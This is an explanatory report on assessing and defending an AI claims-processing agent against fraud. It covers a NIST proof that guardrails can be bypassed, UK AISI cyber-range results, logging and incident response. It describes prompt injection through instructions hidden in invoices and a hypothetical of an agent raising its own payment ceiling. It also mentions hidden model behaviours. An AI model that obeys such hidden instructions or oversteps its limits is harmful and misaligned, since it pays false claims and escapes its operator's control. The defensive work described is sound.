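There are infinitely many forbidden prompts, because anyone can lengthen one by adding something harmless, such as a question about the weather and a request to ignore it. The central theorem is that for every checker, there is a true statement about forbidden prompts that the checker cannot confirm, whatever proof it receives.

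The argument comes from the logician Kurt Gödel, who showed in 1931 that a fixed set of mathematical rules can't prove every true mathematical statement. Vassilev adapts a 1974 version by Gregory Chaitin that concerns the length of computer programs:

1. Pick a large number *n* and consider the statement "every program that outputs prompt *x* is longer than *n* bits". Only finitely many programs have *n* bits or fewer, and each outputs at most one prompt. The statement is therefore true of infinitely many forbidden prompts.
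2. Write a program that searches through all forbidden prompts and all possible proofs, and outputs the first prompt for which the checker confirms the statement.
3. This program is short, because the only part that grows with *n* is the number *n* itself. If *n* is a million, writing it takes 20 bits. If the rest takes 10,000 bits, the whole program has 10,020.
4. If the program ever output a prompt, it would be a short program that outputs something no short program can output. That is impossible, so the checker never confirms the statement for any prompt.

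Vassilev gives a second version for real models, which can read only a limited amount of text at once. That limit makes the number of possible prompts finite, but nobody has the resources to test them all.

Vassilev's conclusion that some adversarial prompts will evade any policy doesn't follow from the theorem alone. The statement that the checker can't confirm is about program length, and a filter can block a prompt without that information. The conclusion can only hold for guardrails that let useful requests through, since blocking every email would stop every attack. Better support comes from Vassilev's informal argument that the rules are finite but people can disguise a harmful request in endless ambiguous ways. The adaptive tests that broke most of twelve published defences also support the conclusion.

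Even if a bypass always exists, the proof doesn't show how to find one or how hard the search would be. It applies equally to a bypass that takes a fraudster an afternoon and one that would take a government ten years. It is a reason to keep testing the claims agent's filter, but an assessor can't use it to work out whether attacks succeed 2% or 8% of the time. It also doesn't weaken the £500 limit, which ordinary software enforces.

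### What NIST recommends

When NIST announced the proof in June 2026, it recommended that red teams constantly look for new adversarial prompts, that developers keep updating guardrails against those prompts, and that organisations limit the damage from a successful attack and prepare to recover quickly.

Vassilev aims for a state in which "the cost of finding new exploits exceeds attackers' resources". An insurer can aim lower, because a fraudster who wants money will stop once an attack costs more than it pays. With both the filter and the £500 limit in place, each success with fabricated evidence costs the fraudster £400 on average and pays £500. The team working on the checks can therefore aim to cut the success rate from 10% to below 8%, at which point each success would cost more than £500.

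Vassilev says that updates "may be effective", since a prompt that beat the old rules may fail against the new ones. But a new rule can block one wording of an attack and miss others that use the same trick, or it can stop more of the honest claims. After each update, the insurer should therefore try variations on the old attacks and rerun its sample of honest claims.

Limiting damage is the most dependable of the three for the claims agent because it works even when attackers find an attack before the testers do. The payment limit and a short hold on payments both limit damage in this way.

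### How quickly attack costs can fall

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on cyber ranges, which are simulated company networks that a model must break into by itself. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete a range that simulates a small, weakly defended network. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts, according to AISI.

On 1 December, in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), AISI reported results from its hardest range. Zero Energy has stronger security controls, and its designers did not plant a way in. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives the median costs and times:

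| OpenAI model | Successes in completed runs | Median cost | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | $429 | 42.6 hours |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | $168 | 15.4 hours |

The test conditions helped the models. AISI had switched off the safeguards that normally limit help with hacking. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains that the network had automated defences but no security team watching and responding. A setup error also gave the models more access to internal systems than AISI intended, as if they already had a foothold in the network, though they had no login credentials.

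The $168 covers only the use of the model. A real attacker would also have to get a foothold, avoid the safeguards and escape notice, so the figure is not the price of breaking into a real company. But AISI calls the results "a floor, not a ceiling" on what these models can do. For a risk assessor, the comparison between the two successful models is more useful than the $168, because the cost of the same task fell by 61% from one model to the next.

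A fall like that could overturn the claims agent's assessment. Under the £500 limit, tampering with the repair-price feed brings in £150 per attempt on average but costs £550, so fraudsters who want money don't try it. With both controls in place, their best alternative, fabricated evidence, makes a profit of only £10 per attempt, so tampering would become more profitable if its cost fell below £140. Each attempt would then cost the insurer £150 instead of £50, and the yearly loss would reach £60,000 at 400 attempts instead of 1,200. Even before anyone knows whether costs will fall that far, the insurer can add a tampering cost below £140 to its list of things that would reverse the decision.

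Costs also fall when attackers switch to cheaper models. The Decoder's *open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* reports that, for individual hacking tasks both models could solve reliably, AISI put the cost per task at about $12.50 for Claude Opus 4.5 and 28 cents for DeepSeek V4-Pro, an open-weight model. In AISI's internal tests, open-weight models were 6 to 10 months behind the best closed ones in 2025, and the gap later narrowed. AISI warns that this doesn't show whether open-weight models will match the most recent advances. Still, an insurer that counts on AI companies' safeguards to keep an attack expensive should plan for that protection to last only months.

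These changes are too fast for a yearly review. AISI estimated in February 2026 that the length of cybersecurity task the best models could complete with 80% reliability had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. AISI's previous estimate was 8 months. At the faster rate, the length grows almost sixfold in a year. The cost of fraud may not fall as quickly, but the insurer should check its attack costs at least every quarter. Reworking the profit table takes an afternoon, so it doesn't have to wait for the next full test.

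### What to log

The insurer can't reassess the agent properly without records that it starts keeping before anything goes wrong. For each claim, it should keep:

- the email and attachments exactly as they arrived
- the filter's verdict and confidence score
- the records the agent opened, the replies it sent and the payments it made
- the versions of the model, the filter and the agent's instructions
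- any decision by staff, and whether the claim later turned out to be false

Investigators should be able to link claims that share a bank account, a phone number or unusual wording. Otherwise, ten trial claims from one fraud ring may look like ten customers' mistakes. Blocked attempts are worth keeping because a series of small changes in wording shows that somebody is learning how the filter works.

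The logs will contain personal data and attackers' text, so the insurer needs rules on who can read them and when to delete them. If it uses a language model to review the logs, an instruction hidden in an invoice could also affect that model.

Some preparation concerns the system rather than individual claims. In slides for NIST's May 2026 workshop on AI incidents, Saul (2026), who runs an incident response team at Amazon Web Services, recommends listing the accounts and keys a system uses, mapping its data flows, documenting how it fails and deciding in advance what staff can isolate. The insurer's threat model already has a diagram of the data flows but may not include the accounts and keys, which an intruder could use to make payments without going through the agent.

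### Events that force a reassessment

The insurer might use these triggers, with deadlines that it sets for itself:

| Event | First check | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| New version of the model or filter | Resend past successful attacks, then run a short adaptive test | Before it goes live |
| New tool, data source or permission | Redraw the diagram and look for new routes | Before it goes live |
| Incident at another company | Try the same attack on a test copy of the agent | Two working days |
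| Fall in the cost of an attack | Recalculate the profit on every route | Two weeks |
| Unusual attempts | Have a fraud investigator read them together | The same day |

The first trigger works only if the insurer knows that the model has changed. Its contract should require the supplier to give notice of any change, and the insurer can also send the agent the same few test claims every day to see whether the answers differ.

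An incident at another company matters because, as Vassilev points out, attackers who find a weakness in one company's system usually soon use it against others. The insurer might hear of such an incident from its supplier, other insurers or the press.

Government warnings can draw attention to falling costs. After the Zero Energy result, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre wrote in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) that progress in AI "changes the risk calculus for all organisations". The centre had already reported a rise in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*). The warning is too general to give the insurer a new number for its profit table, but it is a good reason to look for one.

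Unusual attempts could include a cluster of claims for £490, the same invoice with slightly different wording, or new customers asking how the insurer checks photographs.

Whoever notices a trigger should tell the risk team, which decides whether the first check is enough. Most checks can end with a dated line in the risk register. If an insurer ran a full reassessment after every software update, staff would soon avoid reporting updates. The risk team should order a full reassessment if a check reveals a new attack route or a result that crosses one of the limits in the decision record, such as a 12% success rate for fabricated evidence. If the estimated loss exceeds the tolerance, the team should tell the chief risk officer the same day.

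### Handling an incident

Official guidance on AI incidents is still developing. NIST (2025) revised SP 800-61, its general guide to cybersecurity incidents, to make incident response part of risk management. IR 8621, NIST's report on the May 2026 workshop, lists another update to that guide as future work, along with evidence collection and clearer responsibilities for developers, deployers and users. Meanwhile, the insurer can settle some of those responsibilities in its contract with the supplier, including who keeps the model's logs and how soon each must report an attack to the other.

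In October 2026, NIST, the US National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published more specific advice. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) contains ten voluntary practices for preparing for, detecting, responding to, recovering from and reporting incidents. The practices are mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents, though they may also apply to companies that deploy such agents.

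They concern "SI control incidents", in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody told it to take and that break its operator's restrictions. A footnote treats prompt injection as an instruction, so if a fraudster's hidden text made the claims agent pay a false claim, that would not count as a control incident. If the agent raised its own payment ceiling to clear a backlog faster, that probably would. The two could look much the same in the payment records at first, so the insurer needs one procedure that covers both.

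Several of the practices suit either case. NIST, NSA and CISA recommend giving an agent only the access it needs, building a way to stop it quickly, running drills, securing the monitoring and checking containment before restarting. They also recommend setting criteria for near-misses. For the insurer, these could include a false claim that the agent approved but an employee happened to catch.

Suppose investigators find that the agent has paid twelve claims with nearly identical invoices. The duty manager switches off automatic payments, so staff have to review every claim. If the agent normally pays 100 claims a day and each review costs £10, reviewing them all costs £1,000 a day, the same as two false payments of £500. The insurer should make this comparison in advance, so that the duty manager can act without asking the head of claims.

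Staff then hold any pending payments, copy the logs and try to reproduce the attack on a test copy of the system. They tell the supplier the same day. If the attack also exposed customers' records, UK data protection law generally gives the insurer 72 hours to notify the regulator. Automatic payments should resume only after the fix has passed a new adaptive test.

The insurer could also warn other insurers. NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a presentation from the workshop, separates formal reports to an authority from the ongoing sharing of information that helps others prevent the same harm. A regulator's report form may not require the wording that got past the filter, which another insurer would need to test its own system.

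### A monthly threshold for the claims agent

With both controls in place, attempts cost the insurer £50 each on average, so the loss reaches the £60,000 tolerance at 1,200 attempts a year, or 100 a month. Waiting to reassess the agent until investigators identify 100 attempts in a month would be much too late.

If investigators spot one attempt in five, the low end of their estimate, 100 identified attempts a month mean 500 real ones. The insurer is then losing £25,000 a month, or £300,000 a year, which is five times the tolerance. The insurer should set the threshold at 20 identified attempts a month to allow for those that investigators miss.

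A threshold of 20 identified attempts a month will cause false alarms. Investigators identified 200 attempts last year, or about 17 a month. If fraudsters kept trying at that rate and each attempt were independent, investigators would identify 20 or more in about one month in four. The insurer could have an investigator read the cases when a month's total reaches 20, and reassess the agent if a quarter's total reaches 60. At last year's rate, a quarterly total of 60 or more would occur by chance in about 9% of quarters.

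The count can also move in the wrong direction. A blocked attempt leaves a record, while a successful one may look like any other paid claim. Suppose fraudsters make 80 attempts a month and investigators spot a quarter of the failures but none of the successes:

| Success rate | False payments | Monthly loss | Failed attempts | Attempts identified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 8 | £4,000 | 72 | 18 |
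| 30% | 24 | £12,000 | 56 | 14 |

When the fraudsters improve, the loss triples but the number of identified attempts falls. A manager watching only that number might think the controls were deterring people.

Investigations also take time. If staff usually discover a false claim two months after the agent pays it, then at the higher rate of 500 attempts a month, the insurer could lose another £50,000 before the problem appears in the count.

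A random audit would reduce these errors. Each month, investigators could closely examine 100 randomly chosen claims from the 2,000 or so that the agent pays. The £60,000 tolerance corresponds to ten false payments a month, and a sample of 100 would miss all ten about 60% of the time. If there were 50, it would include at least one about 92% of the time. The audit would therefore probably reveal a loss far above the tolerance but could easily miss one slightly above it. It would also test the investigators' belief that they spot one attempt in five. If the audit keeps finding false payments that nobody had flagged, the investigators are probably spotting fewer than that, and the threshold of 20 is too high.

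## Where adversary-aware assessment is hard to apply

The random audit of paid claims works only if the auditor can recognise a false claim. If a forged invoice fools both the agent and the auditor, the insurer will underestimate how much fraud it has. An organisation can reduce this problem and most of those below, but not remove them.

### Successful attacks that nobody records

Public records also miss attacks. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) points out that many databases of AI incidents rely on voluntary reports. They may therefore contain the most publicized incidents rather than the most likely or most severe ones.

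Jackson and colleagues heard similar doubts at their workshop, where 22 experts discussed how to model catastrophic misuse of AI and loss of control over it. Participants said records often show that an incident happened but not which tools the attacker used, and that sources differ widely on the amount of damage. Lists of software vulnerabilities typically don't record whether AI was involved, even when another source confirms that it was.

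An insurer can estimate how much fraud it misses by comparing two ways of finding it. Suppose investigators identify 30 of last year's false payments. A separate check of bank accounts against other insurers' fraud cases identifies 20, including 6 that the investigators also found. The bank check caught 6 of the investigators' 30, or a fifth. If it catches a fifth of all false payments, the total is 20 ÷ 0.2 = 100, of which the insurer has found 44 and missed 56.

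Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake the same way. The method assumes that the two checks are independent, which is doubtful here. A careful fraud ring that forges good invoices and opens a new bank account for each claim would escape both, so the true total is probably above 100.

Organisations can also pool what they know. The workshop's participants wanted a trusted body outside government and industry to collect reports. They cited NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System, which exists because companies hesitated to give data directly to regulators. They also suggested legal protection for organisations that disclose a risk before anyone has a fix. The insurer would learn from these reports about attacks that others had caught, but not about any that nobody had noticed.

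### Estimates that nobody can check

Analysts can test a flood model against flood records. Jackson and colleagues explain that nobody can test models of catastrophic AI misuse this way, because the events haven't happened and the models are meant to prevent them.

The insurer is better off, since it can compare the false payments it predicted with those it finds. But if it launches with both the filter and the £500 limit, it won't learn what fraudsters would have done with the filter alone, so it can't fully check the comparison behind its decision.

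Workshop participants suggested some partial checks. Assessors can vary each input to see how much the result changes, and check whether the same inputs remain the most important when different experts supply the numbers. They can also test one part of a model by experiment, for example by measuring how much an AI system helps novice hackers. Participants doubted that more detailed models would be more accurate. Each extra input also adds more possible links to estimate. Going from five inputs to ten raises the number of pairs that might be related from 10 to 45.

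Experts may also disagree about the inputs. Suppose one fraud specialist thinks fabricated evidence fools the claims agent 5% of the time and another thinks 20%. At 500 attempts a year, and with the other figures from the earlier profit comparison, they would predict these losses:

| Controls | Loss if the rate is 5% | Loss if the rate is 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Filter | £80,000 | £200,000 |
| £500 limit | £50,000 | £50,000 |
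| Both | £0 | £50,000 |

The specialists agree that the limit is better than the filter, so the insurer can choose the limit without resolving their disagreement. They disagree about whether to add the filter to the limit, which would save £50,000 a year at one rate and nothing at the other. Further tests of fabricated evidence are therefore worth paying for only if the insurer is considering using both controls together.

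Jackson and colleagues recommend using several risk models, as climate scientists do, because models that give different estimates of harm may still rank the controls in the same order. However, experts can agree because they have all overlooked the same thing. Using language models in place of scarce human experts may make this problem worse. Jackson and colleagues describe research in which language models gave useful estimates but were biased towards well-documented subjects and inconsistent with one another. Using an AI model to estimate how dangerous AI models are is also circular.

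The workshop participants didn't settle who should build and check risk models. Some wanted AI developers to produce a first version that independent evaluators could challenge. They warned against letting one organisation both advise a developer and audit it. Others liked the example of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which combines many independent models, but noted that governments have pressed it to be conservative.

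### Attackers who don't want money

A profit table is little use for assessing attackers who aren't after money, such as a state that wants to be able to cut off a city's power, or an abusive former partner who wants a customer's new address from the claims agent. The head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has attributed three quarters of cyberattacks on the country's infrastructure to hostile states, according to RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure*.

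For these attackers, assessors can ask what the person would need to know and do, and whether they could do it. A tester could play the former partner and try to get the new address out of the agent using the customer's date of birth, old address and policy number. The insurer can also remove what the attacker wants, for example by preventing the agent from including an address in any reply, so that even a determined former partner couldn't get it from the agent.

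This doesn't work against someone who wants to disrupt the insurer, because the agent has to process claims and any claimant can send it thousands of bad ones. Assessors also can't calculate how difficult an attack must be before a vengeful person gives up, or how many such people there are. The former partner can also still ring the call centre.

### Rare attacks with catastrophic results

Some industries set numerical limits on the risk of disaster. Ziosi and colleagues note that US aviation rules allow a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing no more than once in a billion flight hours. The UK's nuclear regulator regards a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant per year as unacceptable. AI developers more often use capability thresholds, which require extra safeguards once a model can do something dangerous. These thresholds don't measure how likely anyone is to use the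 model to cause harm.

Experience can't confirm such small probabilities. Dividing 3 by the number of trials without an incident gives an approximate upper limit on the chance of an incident per trial. Showing that the yearly chance is below 1 in 10,000 would therefore take about 30,000 years of operation without an incident, added up across all similar systems. Confirming the earlier estimate of 1 in 2,000 for a leak of medical records from the claims agent would take about 6,000 years, and attackers would change in that time.

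The estimates are also likely to be too low. Jackson and colleagues report that many current methods may give only a lower bound, because assessors can model only some of the ways a disaster could happen. A lower bound can help an organisation compare controls, but it can't show that a system is safe enough.

Limiting the damage is often more practical. If the claims agent handles about 100 claims a day, the insurer could stop it from opening more than 150 customer records a day. An attacker could then steal at most 150 records a day instead of the whole database. But an AI developer can't protect against everything this way, since a single detailed answer about a biological weapon might cause a catastrophe.

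Deciding how much of this risk to accept is harder still. Ziosi and colleagues observe that many developers consider only the risk that a new model adds to a baseline, such as the models already on the market. The total risk can keep growing even when each addition looks small. Cost-benefit analysis also works poorly when so much is uncertain and so many harms are hard to price.

### Suppliers who limit testing and change the product

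The insurer doesn't own the model behind the claims agent. It can send the model text and read the replies, but it probably can't inspect the model's training data or inner workings. Ziosi and colleagues cite research showing that tests with only this kind of access miss some risks. Suppliers have reasons to refuse further access, such as the danger that somebody will steal the model.

Even during ordinary attack testing, a supplier's software might wrongly flag the insurer's testers as criminals and suspend the account, which would also stop the insurer from processing real claims. Researchers have proposed "safe harbour" agreements to protect people who test AI systems in good faith. The insurer can ask for similar protection in its contract, along with the right to stay on an old version of the model while it tests a new one.

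If the supplier won't allow more access, a report from an outside tester may help, but the insurer should ask who chose and paid the tester. Ziosi and colleagues describe research on early AI audits in which the developer often chose and paid the auditor, set the scope, and could sometimes veto publication of bad results.

A list of the system's components can help too. *SoK* (Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2026), a review of AI security in critical infrastructure, discusses an "AI bill of materials", which records the models, data and software a product depends on. If a component turned out to be compromised, the insurer could quickly check whether the claims agent used it. The tools for making these lists are immature, though, and a component of known origin can still behave badly.

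Contracts can't resolve every conflict. If the supplier discovers a serious weakness, it may need to change the model before any customer can test the new version. A small customer may have to accept the supplier's standard terms. A model with a hidden behaviour can pass every test that doesn't include the behaviour's trigger.

### Research that doesn't match working conditions

Thapa and colleagues work at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency. They analysed 226 sources and found five recurring gaps between security research on AI and the conditions in places such as power grids and hospitals:

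| Gap | What researchers often assume | What operators face |
|---|---|---|
| Tempo | They can measure new capabilities in a controlled setting | Staff need time to check, approve and escalate a response |
| Visibility | They can inspect the data, model and other components | Suppliers control these and reveal little |
| Scope | The system has clear boundaries | It shares models and data with other systems |
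| Oversight | A human is in charge | That human needs enough time and authority to overrule the AI |
| Capacity | Skilled staff and good tools are available | The organisation still has to develop them |

They also identify four reasons promising research doesn't reach operators. Principles such as "human oversight" don't specify what staff should do, many tools are still prototypes, experiments leave out working conditions, and overlapping rules make it unclear who is responsible. An adaptive test that needs two weeks on an isolated copy may be practical for the claims agent but impossible for a control system that nobody can copy or switch off.

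They recommend measuring the time from the start of an attack to its containment, as well as detection accuracy. Suppose the claims agent's filter raises an alert within a second on Friday evening, but nobody reads it until Monday. Despite accurate detection, the insurer makes false payments for more than two days. A drill would expose this problem at little cost.

The review has little evidence on some of the most serious harms. It found 157 sources on new attack and defence capabilities but only 23 on failures that spread from one system to another. Thapa and colleagues caution that these counts reflect published evidence, not how often incidents happen.

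### Small organisations without red teams

Ziosi and colleagues note that few organisations can carry out a rigorous outside evaluation, because it takes specialist skills and computing power. The workshop's participants said that experts who understand both AI and a particular field are even rarer. A firm of twelve people is unlikely to employ one.

Small firms could share the cost of a specialist test. If it cost £30,000, ten firms using the same product could pay £3,000 each. However, the testers would examine only the shared product, not each firm's settings, staff or payment checks. The shared product is also a better target for fraudsters, because they could try an attack that worked on one firm against the other nine. The firms would need to warn one another quickly, even though they compete for customers.

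### Legal, compliance and security staff who work apart

At the insurer, lawyers might negotiate the supplier's contract, compliance staff fill in the risk register and security staff monitor the agent. Each team can do its job well without anyone noticing that the contract forbids the tests the register relies on.

McNamara, a threat hunter who has also been a nurse practitioner for 20 years, describes a similar gap with human oversight. Governance staff may record that a person reviews the AI's recommendations. In the hospitals where McNamara worked, care teams accepted those recommendations so readily that the AI's recommendation became the decision. A compliance officer who reads only the written procedure would miss this.

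The teams should go through at least one attack together, from the fraudster's first email to the call to the regulator. For each step, they can write down who decides and what that person needs to know. Thapa and colleagues found that responsibility for approving updates, checking suppliers' components and falling back to manual work is often unclear, so those decisions are a good place to start.

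The teams may have real conflicts that a meeting won't resolve. Privacy staff may want to delete claimants' emails after a month, while investigators need them for a year to recognise a fraud ring that works slowly. Lawyers may worry that a written list of known weaknesses could be used against the insurer in court. Someone senior has to settle these questions, and their decisions may make the assessment less accurate.

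### Would basic security do more good?

Many organisations have unpatched software, reused passwords and forgotten accounts. Fixing these might prevent more harm than modelling attackers, and good evidence supports this view.

In November 2026, NCSC's *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* described attacks by people using AI agents built for hacking. Martin reports that the NCSC found good security practice could prevent nearly everything it had seen, even though such attacks had risen markedly since September. None of the weaknesses was new, but the agents were faster, cheaper and more thorough, so they could find in minutes a forgotten key that might once have gone unnoticed for years.

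The most advanced models often use simple methods too. During security tests in the summer of 2026, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems, in most cases by basic means such as reusing exposed credentials, according to *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026).

Attackers also ignore most known software flaws. The security firm VulnCheck found that they exploit about 1.4% of recorded vulnerabilities, as Clubic reported in November 2026. That would be roughly 1,400 of the more than 100,000 recorded that year. An organisation that promptly fixes those flaws and protects its passwords may avoid most attacks without drawing an attack tree.

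This is a strong argument about what to do first. If the insurer's administrators log in with only a password, the insurer should add a second login check before it pays for an adaptive test.

The figures are less reassuring about the future. The NCSC can count only attacks that somebody noticed, and it says today's hacking agents are noisy and easy to detect but later ones may not be. Even if the share of flaws exploited stayed at 1.4%, the number exploited would rise as the total grows. Martin (2026) reported on 3 November, in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, that experts had not yet seen exploitation rise with the number of flaws, though an increase could take time to show up.

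More importantly, basic security doesn't cover some of the routes into an AI system. A fraudster who hides an instruction in an invoice doesn't need a stolen password or an unpatched server. The email arrives through the normal channel, and the agent is allowed to read it and make the payment. Fabricated photographs arrive the same way. Neither attack would normally appear in a list of software vulnerabilities, so the 1.4% figure doesn't measure how common they are.

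Thapa and colleagues give a more dangerous hypothetical example, in which an electricity grid's operators use an AI assistant that reads engineering manuals and suppliers' notices. An attacker tampers with one of those sources, and the assistant recommends a plausible but unsafe switching action, which an operator under time pressure accepts. Better security at the supplier might have prevented the tampering, but the grid company could have patched all its own computers and still been exposed.

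The NCSC recommends both basic security work and attacker modelling. After AISI's Zero Energy result, it told organisations to reassess their risk, expose less to the internet and patch within hours, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*. Its advice on AI agents includes limiting their access, modelling the threats to them and planning for incidents, Greenberg reports for the news site Digit. Organisations should therefore do the basic work everywhere and save attacker modelling for systems like the claims agent.

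### A reduced version for a small organisation

Suppose a broker with twelve staff uses an AI agent to pay claims of up to £500 on an insurer's behalf. The broker has already dealt with passwords, updates and unused accounts. It could then do a small adversary-aware assessment in about two days:

| Step | What the broker does | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| One attacker profile | Describes a patient fraudster who wants money and can send many claims | Attackers with other aims, such as a former partner or an angry employee |
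| Three routes | Considers hidden instructions, fabricated evidence and a stolen staff password | Routes that nobody thinks of in an afternoon, and most displacement |
| One adaptive test | Has two people who know the controls try ten ideas for hidden instructions, in five wordings each, on a test copy | A precise success rate, and any measurement of the other two routes |
| One limit on damage | Sets the payment software to stop automatic payments at £2,000 a day | Protection for customers' records, and quick payment on busy days |

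The limit is the most important step because it works even if the other three are wrong. It also fits the NCSC's interim advice from August 2026. The agency urged organisations to use isolation, human oversight and tightly controlled access to limit what agents can damage, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*.

A member of staff has to check the payments every working morning. The broker could then lose up to £2,000 on a normal day, or £6,000 from Friday to Sunday, before anyone had a chance to notice. If that person can't recognise a false claim, the daily limit allows losses of up to £730,000 a year. Phoning a few of the garages each week would make the check much more useful.

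The test can reveal an obvious weakness but can't show that the agent is safe. If all 50 attempts fail, the true success rate could still be about 6%, or as high as 26% if the five wordings of each idea always work or fail together. The two testers may also be less skilled than a professional fraudster.

After a storm, honest customers could use up the £2,000 payment limit by mid-morning, and staff would have to approve the remaining claims by hand. The broker should plan for that, because staff under pressure may raise the limit. The broker should also get a fuller assessment before letting the agent open medical records, since a payment limit would not prevent a leak.
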